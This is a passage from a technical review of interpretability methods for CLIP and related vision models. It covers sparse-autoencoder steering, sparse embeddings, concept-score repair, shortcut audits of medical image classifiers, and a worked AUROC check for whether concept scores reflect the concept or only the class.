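| Last-layer reconstruction, units amplified | 62.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Visual Sparse Steering | 64.5 | 52.7 | 58.1 |

With the ViT-B/16 encoder, steering raised accuracy by 4.1, 1.1 and 1.8 points on the three datasets.

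Reconstruction loses information that the classifier needs. The loss was largest on Tiny-ImageNet, where the autoencoder left 51% of the feature variance unexplained, compared with 28% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on CUB-200. A concept can therefore be present in CLIP's features but missing from the autoencoder's units. Visual Sparse Steering avoids most of this loss because it keeps the original vector.

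The formula also shows that the gains don't depend on the units being meaningful. Write the original features as

x = b + d + e

where d = x̃ − b is the part that the units capture and e is the part that they miss. Multiplying the units by γ changes the reconstruction by (γ − 1)d, so the steered features, before rescaling, are

x̂ = b + [1 + λ(γ − 1)]d + e

The best settings on CIFAR-100 were γ = 1.5 and λ = 2.1, which multiply d by 2.05 and leave b and e unchanged. If the autoencoder were perfect, e would be zero and the method would move each image away from b, which is usually close to the average feature vector. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the method as steering away from this average, which they call the centroid. A researcher could do that without an autoencoder by subtracting part of the average from every image. Comparing the two methods would show how much the autoencoder's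 units contribute.

In another experiment, the researchers set the most active units to zero, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 1.7%. They conclude that the learned concepts are essential for classification. But the experiment removes these units all at once, so it is weak evidence that any one of them matches a concept.

### When the autoencoder doesn't fit the images

Each result above comes from an autoencoder fitted to training images from the same dataset. Chatzoudis and colleagues also fitted one shared autoencoder to CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet, and used it to steer ViT-B/32 on these and other datasets. The table shows accuracy (%) for CUB-200 and six datasets outside the shared autoencoder's training data.

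| Dataset | CLIP, no steering | Shared autoencoder | Dataset's own autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| Aircraft | 24.9 | 18.6 | 27.7 |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8 | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Flowers | 63.7 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| Food | 80.7 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5 | 79.7 | 81.0 |

Steering lowered the aircraft dataset's score by 6 points with the shared autoencoder but raised it by 3 with the dataset's own autoencoder. CLIP and its class names were the same in both cases, so the failure came from the shared autoencoder rather than a gap in CLIP's features. On the bird photographs, the shared autoencoder reconstructed the features worse than predicting their average would have. Birds made up only a small part of its training data, so it can represent rare subjects poorly, much as CLIP does when subjects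 are rare in its pretraining data.

Reconstruction error can flag this problem without labels. Chatzoudis and colleagues tried skipping steering whenever an image's error exceeded a threshold. On the aircraft dataset, this switched off steering for nearly every image and restored CLIP's original accuracy. But the check can't detect when CLIP lacks a concept, because the autoencoder is trained only to reproduce what CLIP encodes.

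### Which classes gain and lose

Steering raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 by an average of 3.4 points, but accuracy on some individual classes changes much more. The table lists the ten largest gains and the ten largest losses for ViT-B/32, with accuracy (%) before and after steering.

| Gaining class | Before | After | Losing class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 55 | 80 | Aquarium fish | 82 | 61 |
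| Forest | 35 | 58 | Beetle | 64 | 49 |
| Man | 53 | 74 | Sweet pepper | 70 | 58 |
| Bus | 51 | 68 | Tulip | 78 | 71 |
| Snake | 61 | 76 | Maple tree | 57 | 50 |
| Woman | 57 | 71 | Flatfish | 55 | 49 |
| Trout | 18 | 32 | Willow tree | 46 | 41 |
| Cockroach | 49 | 62 | Lamp | 75 | 70 |
| Bridge | 72 | 83 | Lawn mower | 100 | 96 |
| Rose | 58 | 68 | Kangaroo | 72 | 68 |

In the table, the classes that lost accuracy under steering were ones that CLIP had already recognised relatively well, at 70% on average, compared with 51% for the classes that gained and 61% for the whole dataset. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a class that starts at 100% can't improve, while one at 18% has plenty of room to. Each class also has only 100 test images, so the smaller losses amount to four or five images.

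High accuracy on a class also doesn't prove that CLIP represents it well. CLIP labelled every lawn mower correctly, but "lawn mower" was also its most common wrong label for tractors. If CLIP assigns a label too readily, its accuracy will be high on that class but reduced on similar ones.

The formula for x̂ suggests why steering would correct this. Some class names match the average image better than others, which gives them an advantage on every photograph. Steering reduces the weight of the average relative to what is distinctive about the image, so those classes lose part of that advantage. This would explain why several losing classes have a similar class among the gainers: beetle and cockroach, tulip and rose, aquarium fish and trout. Alternatively, a losing class may depend on details that the autoencoder misses, since these also lose weight relative to d. Measuring how often CLIP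 wrongly predicts each class before and after steering would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Building the sparse units into CLIP

A sparse autoencoder fitted to CLIP after training always loses some information. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) avoid reconstruction in *Sparse CLIP* by making CLIP's shared embedding itself sparse. They expand it to 55,296 dimensions, set all negative values to zero, and train with CLIP's usual matching task. In their main ViT-L/14 model, only 0.66% of the units (about 365) are active on average.

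This model was about as accurate as an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. It averaged 75.6% against the ordinary model's 75.1% on six general classification tests, and 81.0% against 80.4% on six more specialised ones. It was worse at matching photographs with captions, ranking the right photograph first 43.7% of the time against 45.5%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, whereas captions often describe several subjects. If so, its units would be poorly suited to explanations that involve the background.

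Sparse CLIP makes it easier to see what a unit does, because images and texts share the same units. Before scaling for length, the score of image x with text t is the sum over units of u_j(x)u_j(t), and no term is negative. Suppressing the "snow" unit in a photograph's features removes that unit's term from the score of every text. Boosting a unit can't raise the score of a text that doesn't activate it. Qin and colleagues also trained a chatbot on these features and showed, as a proof of concept, that they could steer it through the visual units.

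Their measure of interpretability is less convincing. It measures how similar the images that activate a unit are in the embedding of OpenAI's original CLIP. The sparser of their two models scored 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with 0.521 for the better of two autoencoders fitted to CLIP and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. But if OpenAI's CLIP can't distinguish huskies from malamutes, a unit that mixes the two breeds will score just as well as one that separates them.

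### Replacing a cat with a dog

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP with DINOv2, a later version of DINO, as image encoders in chatbots that accept images. A linear projector turns the encoder's patch vectors into inputs for a language model. The researchers trained the projector so that an autoencoder already fitted to the language model's text features could also reconstruct the visual inputs. The names of the autoencoder's units therefore came from text, without using CLIP.

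To remove a cat from the chatbot's description, the researchers subtracted the "cat" direction from the patches inside the box around the animal. To replace it with a dog, they added the "dog" direction there. A second language model scored the new descriptions for 100 photographs: 0 if the change failed, 1 if it worked but added false details, and 2 if it worked without adding any. In the table, location accuracy is how often the patch that most strongly activated an object's unit lay inside the object's box.

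| Encoder and language model | Location accuracy | Removal score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Gemma 2B | 0.93 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| DINOv2, Gemma 9B | 0.92 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| DINOv2, Llama 8B | 0.91 | 1.29 | 1.56 |
| CLIP, Gemma 2B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| CLIP, Gemma 9B | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| CLIP, Llama 8B | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Wrong names probably don't explain CLIP's low scores, because the same named directions worked with DINOv2. CLIP also has the concept of a cat, since in one example the chatbot with CLIP described a cat correctly. But it still described a cat after the researchers subtracted "cat" from the patches that showed it. Kravets and colleagues conclude that CLIP doesn't keep information about an object in the patches where the object appears, so editing those patches doesn't remove it.

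Location can't be the whole explanation, because with Gemma 9B, CLIP's location accuracy tripled to 0.64 but its removal score didn't improve. The method also seems poorly suited to CLIP. Earlier methods that fit autoencoders to CLIP's own features reached 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement in the same test, though often with false details. The comparison shows that this kind of local steering is unreliable with CLIP, but it doesn't show that CLIP is hard to steer in general.

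### Keeping only the relevant directions

Steering can also discard directions instead of amplifying them. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CLAY*, use this to search for images that are alike in one chosen respect, such as dog breed. A language model writes prompts about that respect, and CLIP encodes them. The method finds the 50 directions along which the text vectors vary most and projects every image vector onto them. (It first rotates the image vectors so that their average matches the average of the texts, which improved results by about 1 to 3 points.)

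Suppose the features contain one number for colour and one for the scene. A red cup in a kitchen is (1, 3), a red cup on a beach is (1, −3), and a blue cup in a kitchen is (−1, 3). The cosine is 0.8 between the two kitchen cups and −0.8 between the two red cups, because the scene coordinate is larger than the colour coordinate. Projecting onto the colour coordinate changes the cosine to −1 for the kitchen cups and 1 for the red cups. If the colour coordinate were 0 for all three cups, the projected vectors would all be zero and their cosines would be undefined.

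The table shows mean average precision, which is 100 when all the matching images rank above the others. The last four rows use computer-generated pictures of simple objects.

| What should match | CLIP | CLIP with CLAY | SigLIP | SigLIP with CLAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breed | 37.9 | 79.3 | 59.3 | 84.7 |
| Car model | 30.5 | 51.1 | 64.6 | 78.0 |
| Aircraft model | 20.9 | 28.4 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
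| Colour | 19.9 | 67.9 | 20.0 | 73.2 |
| Shape | 61.7 | 72.1 | 77.7 | 88.6 |
| Texture | 18.1 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 26.1 |
| Number of objects | 13.9 | 21.8 | 13.0 | 22.7 |

CLIP's vectors already contained information about dog breeds and colours, but other content had outweighed it. For aircraft, however, SigLIP without any projection did much better than CLIP with projection, so the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of directions.

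The small gains for texture and number could mean that neither encoder represents them well, or that the prompts led to the wrong 50 directions. At least some information about number survives, because Lim and colleagues found that the projected images tended to line up in order of count. Choosing the directions from labelled images instead of text would show whether the prompts are the problem.

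### What steering can't add

These results fit the claim that steering can reweight what an embedding contains but can't add what it lacks. Part of the claim follows from logic, because if two photographs have exactly the same features, any change computed from those features alone will leave them identical. If their features differ slightly, steering can enlarge the difference, which is probably what happened with colour.

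Steering can still insert a concept, as when the chatbot described a dog that wasn't in the photograph, but this adds no information about the photograph. A steering rule can also bring in information from outside CLIP. VS2++, an extension of Visual Sparse Steering, uses DINOv2 to find the 50 most similar training images and sorts them into two groups by the class that CLIP predicts for each. It then moves the features towards the larger group and away from the other. For ViT-B/32, this raised accuracy by 16.0 points on CIFAR-100 but only 1.1 on CUB-200. When the images were grouped by their true labels instead, the gains were 20.9 and 7.1 points.

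Chatzoudis and colleagues take the gains with true labels as evidence that the useful features are already there and that the hard part is selecting them. But the neighbours and their labels supply information that CLIP may not have. The autoencoder also isn't always needed. On CIFAR-100, using the difference between the two groups' average CLIP vectors gave 77.2%, while VS2++ with the same kind of groups gave 77.1%.

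### Wrong name or missing feature?

Suppose a researcher amplifies an autoencoder unit named "red beak" in a bird classifier built on CLIP, and the parrot logit doesn't change. The name may be wrong, the feature may be missing, or the classifier may not use red beaks. Photographs with human labels for beak colour, balanced across species, can help distinguish these cases. The researcher trains one linear classifier to detect red beaks from CLIP's features and another from the autoencoder's units, then checks whether the named unit detects them by itself.

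| From CLIP's features | From all the units | From the named unit | Likely reason for the failed steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | CLIP's features lack the concept |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The autoencoder lost it |
| Works | Works | Fails | The unit has the wrong name |
| Works | Works | Works | The bird classifier doesn't use it, or the step was too small or in the wrong direction |

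The researcher can learn something about how the classifier makes its decisions only from the last row. A linear classifier can miss a concept that the features encode in a more complicated way, so the first row is less certain than it looks.

Some classes in CIFAR-100 would be good candidates for this test. VS2++ raised accuracy on possums and caterpillars, which CLIP had recognised less than a third of the time, to 65% and 68%. But accuracy fell from 6% to 2% on "ray" and from 18% to 15% on "mouse". A ray can also be a beam of light, and a mouse can be a computer accessory. Steering changes only the image's features, so it can't help much if the text vector for the class name represents the wrong meaning. The features may also be part of the problem, because the steering directions for mouse and shrew were similar, with a cosine of 0.89, as were those for ray and shark, at 0.81. If a linear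 classifier trained on labelled photographs can recognise rays from CLIP's features, a clearer class name such as "stingray" may be enough to fix the problem.

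## Explanations for fine-grained, medical and other specialist classes

Most of the tests so far used everyday objects and common animals, which appear in many of CLIP's training captions. An ornithologist may need an explanation that refers to a bird's nape, and a dermatologist may need one that refers to a mole's border, but captions on the web rarely mention either. They can rely on CLIP anyway, correct its scores with human labels, or replace it with an embedding trained on images from their field.

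### Accurate classes, inaccurate concepts

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared CLIP's concept scores with human labels on three datasets. For each dataset, they built a concept bottleneck model in which OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 scored each image against a list of human-written attributes and a linear layer predicted the class from those scores. They then corrected the scores using some of the human labels. The table gives accuracy (%) before and after the correction.

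| Dataset | Attributes | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, repaired | Concept accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 312 | 75.8 | 24.4 | 81.5 | 63.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 90.1 | 49.0 | 93.2 | 81.1 |
| RIVAL10 (everyday objects and animals) | 18 | 95.6 | 58.9 | 98.5 | 77.5 |

On CUB, the bottleneck identified the right species in three out of four photographs, although its concept accuracy was only 24%. Leakage could explain the difference.

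The concept figures need some caution, because Selvaraj and colleagues don't give the rule that turns a score into a right or wrong answer. Many of the 312 attributes are alternatives, such as a red, orange or yellow bill, so any one bird lacks most of them. A labeller that always answered "absent" would get far more than 24% right by ordinary yes/no accuracy. CLIP's low figure may therefore come partly from a bad cut-off between "present" and "absent". Its eight highest scores for one bird all lay between 0.246 and 0.292, so a small change in the cut-off could reverse many answers. The repair trains the scores to match the labels, which would fix a bad cut-off even if CLIP already ranked the images correctly. AUROC would separate a bad cut-off from poor ranking, because it depends only on the ranking.

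The examples do suggest a weakness in CLIP, though. For an orange and black bird, CLIP's top eight phrases included an orange bill and an orange wing. After the repair, the top eight included a black wing and a black nape. Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts. A CLIP-based method could therefore give the name "orange wing" to a neuron that responds to this bird's black wings.

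### What the repair teaches the scores

The repair adds a correction to each CLIP score. A learned matrix computes this correction from the average of the image's patch vectors. Training combines three losses. The first moves the scores towards the human labels on images that have them, and the second rewards correct class predictions. The third makes the scores similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes.

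For birds, the repair used concept labels for nine images per species, or 30% of the dataset's labels. With 200 species and 312 attributes, that is about 560,000 labels. The repair needed 1.4% of the labels for AwA2 and 0.1% for RIVAL10.

Making scores similar within a class can also make them reflect the class instead of the concept. On CUB, the spread of the scores within a species fell from 0.19 to 0.08, while the distance between species grew from 3.28 to 7.04. The repaired score for "red crown" might therefore stay high for a young bird that hasn't grown one yet.

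This is clearer in AwA2, whose human labels describe whole species rather than individual photographs. After the repair, the top concepts included "smelly" for a photograph of a chimpanzee and "hunter" for one of a fox. A photograph can't show a smell, so the score must come from recognising the animal. A concept accuracy of 81% on such labels is therefore weak evidence that the scores reflect what is in the picture.

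Expert attributes can also be too coarse. California gulls and western gulls have almost the same attributes even in the human labels, and the repaired model misclassified 27 of the 30 California gulls in the test set. Selvaraj and colleagues added 128 phrases from a language model for these gulls and two similar species of tern, and the errors on California gulls fell to 14. However, they had chosen these species because the model misclassified them on the same test set, so some of the improvement could be luck. The new phrases also use CLIP's unrepaired scores, so they may help the model separate the gulls without describing how the gulls differ.

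### Chest X-rays with a planted shortcut

Nicolson and colleagues tested TextCAVs on a medical classifier with a known fault. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that detects conditions such as atelectasis (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public dataset. They replaced OpenAI's CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version for biomedical images, and used 5,000 random sentences from radiologists' reports as concepts.

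To create the fault, Nicolson and colleagues trained a second classifier on data that excluded every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device, which the classifier could use as a shortcut. For each classifier, they took the 50 sentences with the highest sensitivity for atelectasis and judged for themselves what each one described.

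| Result for atelectasis | Standard classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sentences related to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
| Top 50 sentences related to support devices | 13 | 44 |
| AUROC on the ordinary test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |

These counts are good evidence that the explanations depend on the target model, because BiomedCLIP and the sentences were the same for both classifiers. The biased classifier's AUROC also rose to 0.81 on a test set with the same bias, which suggests that it used the shortcut.

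Some of the change could still come from the map between the two embeddings. If the researchers fitted the second map on the biased data, the direction for "nasogastric tube" may include features of collapsed lungs, since the two appeared together more often there. Fitting both maps on the full dataset would rule this out.

The 13 device sentences for the standard classifier are harder to interpret. This classifier too may use devices as evidence, since patients with collapsed lungs often need them. But if about a quarter of all 5,000 sentences mention devices, a random 50 would include about 13.

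This shortcut was also fairly easy to find. Nicolson and colleagues trained another classifier to detect support devices, and it reached an AUROC of 0.92. Radiologists also often mention devices in their reports. TextCAVs might not find a shortcut based on something that reports leave out, such as the X-ray's exposure.

### Skin lesions and the colour red

Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to audit a VGG-16 convolutional network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. They named its neurons with WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model trained on skin lesions. The concept set included signs that dermatologists look for, such as a ragged border or a blue-white veil, and artefacts known from earlier studies, such as rulers and plasters. Neurons named after red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the "not melanoma" class, while ruler neurons contributed slightly more to melanoma.

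The researchers tried two corrections. In the first, they removed the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer, that they had labelled as artefacts. In the second, they retrained the network after removing images with artefacts and pasting artefacts onto other images at random. Both corrections improved accuracy on clean images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

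The two corrections differed much more when Dreyer and colleagues added artefacts to the test images. After they removed neurons, a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive. The audit had therefore found a real problem but not all the neurons responsible for it. WhyLesionCLIP may have labelled some of them differently, or many neurons may each respond slightly to redness.

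The direction of this effect is also surprising. If red skin counts as evidence against melanoma, a red tint should make the network more accurate on non-melanoma images, not less. The network may treat an artificial tint differently from naturally red skin. These tests only concern the artefacts, so they don't show whether the neurons named after medical signs, such as "blue-white veil", respond to those signs.

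In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a linear classifier trained on WhyLesionCLIP's image vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify two units that responded to red or pink backgrounds and contributed 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output on average. When they added red to the test images, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions, as we would expect if the classifier treats redness as evidence against melanoma. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the images and measured the classifier's predictions, without using CLIP to judge the result.

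Dreyer and colleagues then retrained the linear classifier while adding random amounts of the "red" direction to the image vectors. Adding red to the images now lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. Most of the effect seems to have come through this single direction, whereas removing 40 neurons from the VGG-16 hardly helped. After retraining, one of the two units counted as evidence for melanoma. They point out that this is medically valid if the unit responds to the colour of the lesion itself.

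### Tuning CLIP on the right kind of image

*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with a version fine-tuned on MS-CXR, a dataset of chest X-rays with text. The paper's method produces a heat map of the image regions that raise the CLIP score for a given text. For each position in CLIP's last attention layer, it adds up the channels, weighted by how strongly each affects the score. It then multiplies this sum by how closely the position matches the vector that summarises the whole image. The same calculation on the text encoder shows which words matter most.

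The heat map from the original CLIP covered a whole lobe of the lung, and the most important words were "defined" and "lobe". The heat map from the fine-tuned version marked the abnormal area, and the important words included "opacities". The evidence is a pair of example heat maps, with no measurements. If the fine-tuning data included the same X-ray, the improvement might not extend to new patients.

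Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, measured the effect of fine-tuning, but on everyday photographs. They split a CLIP score into contributions from every pair of a word and an image patch. For image x, text t, a black image x₀ and an empty text t₀, the contributions add up to

s(x, t) − s(x₀, t) − s(x, t₀) + s(x₀, t₀)

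This is close to the CLIP score when the three terms with blank inputs are close to zero. The researchers then selected the word for one object, such as "clock", and measured what share of its positive contributions fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. The table shows the median share (%) for two ViT-B/16 models before and after fine-tuning on other images from the same dataset.

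| CLIP model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | COCO | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| OpenAI | Flickr30k | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | COCO | 49.4 | 71.1 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | Flickr30k | 38.2 | 54.6 |

The fine-tuning used only CLIP's usual task of matching images with captions, so the models improved without being trained on any boxes. The weaker model improved the most. This supports fine-tuning when a user has enough captioned images from their field, though the benefit could differ for X-rays or satellite images.

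The results varied widely between classes. Before fine-tuning, the average share for the LAION model was 92% for sheep and 7% for snowboards. Box size may explain some of this gap, because a heat map spread evenly over the picture would put more of its weight inside a large box. But it can't explain the improvement from fine-tuning, because the test images and boxes stayed the same.

Fine-tuning may not fix the errors that matter most for explanations. Moeller and colleagues examined about 200 failures from each of three models and found that roughly half involved scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. More photographs of the same scenes would do little to help a model tell those objects apart. Even when a heat map highlights the right object, it doesn't prove that the score would fall if the object were missing.

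#### Replacing the embedding

A better embedding improves the explanation of another classifier only if the mapping from that classifier's activations to the embedding preserves the improvement. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) trains a small network to predict CLIP's image vector from the activations in every layer of a classifier, then traces a phrase's score back to image regions. For a ResNet-50, 23% of the heat map for an object fell inside the region that annotators had marked, compared with 17% for colours and 7% for parts of objects. CLIP-Dissect's figures were similar, at 20%, 16% and 6%. A lower share is expected for parts because they are small, but explanations of fine-grained classes most often need parts.

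CE-FAM also works with SigLIP, and switching to it only requires retraining the small network. But LG-CAV's small gain from EVA-CLIP suggests that a newer general encoder may not help much. It makes sense to compare the encoders on the concepts the user needs, because a higher average score could come entirely from common objects.

### What a specialist embedding costs

A specialist embedding can have its own biases. WhyLesionCLIP's image vectors encode background redness strongly enough for a classifier to rely on it. Dreyer and colleagues didn't test whether redness also affects the model's text scores. If it raised the score for "regular border", an audit could give that label to a neuron that responds to red skin, and a shortcut would pass as a valid medical sign. This is more likely if the target model and the embedding were trained on similar images, because they may share shortcuts.

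A specialist embedding may also be too narrow or slightly wrong for the task. Selvaraj and colleagues tested PLIP, a CLIP model trained on pathology images from Twitter, on a dataset of white blood cells with 31 attributes. The repair, which used half of the dataset's attribute labels, raised PLIP's attribute accuracy from 42.6% to 64.2%. An ordinary attribute classifier without text reached 66.1%, so someone with that many labels may not need text scores.

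The concepts that an embedding represents also depend on the texts it learnt from. Radiologists' reports describe lungs, hearts and tubes, but seldom mention the lettering in the corner of an X-ray. Suppose a classifier has learnt to recognise a hospital from that lettering because the hospital treats sicker patients. An embedding trained only on reports is unlikely to encode the lettering, so explanations built on it may describe the classifier's predictions with phrases about lungs. OpenAI's CLIP responds strongly to writing in images and might do better on this concept, although it does worse on most medical concepts. Running both embeddings would help, especially if the concept set includes words for the equipment, the setting and the image itself.

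### A check to run before trusting an explanation

Users can test an embedding on the concepts they need by labelling a small sample of images. For each concept, they choose classes in which some images show it and others don't, and record whether it is visible in each image. They then calculate the AUROC of the CLIP score across all the images and separately within each class. If the score only reflects an image's class, its AUROC can be high across all the images but will be close to 0.5 within each class.

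The following example uses invented numbers. A researcher has 100 photographs of each of two parrot species, A and B. A red beak is visible in 90 photographs of species A and 10 of species B. Every photograph of species A gets a higher score for "red beak" than every photograph of species B, whatever the colour of the beak. Within each species, the score's AUROC for detecting a red beak is 0.52.

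Pairing each of the 100 photographs with a red beak with each of the 100 without gives 10,000 pairs. The AUROC across species is the share of these pairs in which the photograph with the red beak scores higher.

| Photograph with red beak | Photograph without | Pairs | Red beak scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | Species B | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Species A | Species A | 900 | 468 |
| Species B | Species B | 900 | 468 |
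| Species B | Species A | 100 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 9,036 |

The high AUROC across species, 0.90, comes almost entirely from recognising the species. A neuron that responds to the wings of species A could be wrongly named "red beak". Kazmierczak and colleagues found the same weakness in CLIP's concept scores on real photographs.

With so few exceptions in each species, the average within-species AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.13. Choosing 50 photographs with a red beak and 50 without for each species would reduce that margin to about 0.08 with the same amount of labelling. The AUROC across species would then fall to 0.51, because the species would no longer help predict beak colour.

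Random concepts show how high a score can get by chance. The researcher scores the same photographs against 100 unrelated phrases, such as "violin", and compares these scores with the labels for "red beak". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12 of the phrases reach 0.90 or more across species because they happen to score higher for species A, and that 95 of them fall between 0.38 and 0.63 within species. The within-species result of 0.52 for "red beak" is then no better than chance, and even 0.90 across species is not unusual.

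Comparing a phrase with related ones is a stricter test. If "red wing" predicts the beak labels as well as "red beak" does, CLIP is probably responding to red anywhere on the bird. Photographs with and without the concept should also be framed similarly, because close-ups can distort the comparison.

If the explanation method uses an aligner, the researcher should repeat the check with the translated features. If a concept passes with CLIP's own image vectors but fails after translation, the target model may lack the concept or the aligner may have lost it. A linear classifier trained on the target model's original features can help show which happened.

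Some concepts can't be tested because they never vary within a class. If every photograph of species A shows a red beak, the researcher would have to edit the beak colour in some photographs or find another species in which it varies. If a concept fails the test, the researcher should remove it from the list or use human labels for it instead of CLIP scores.
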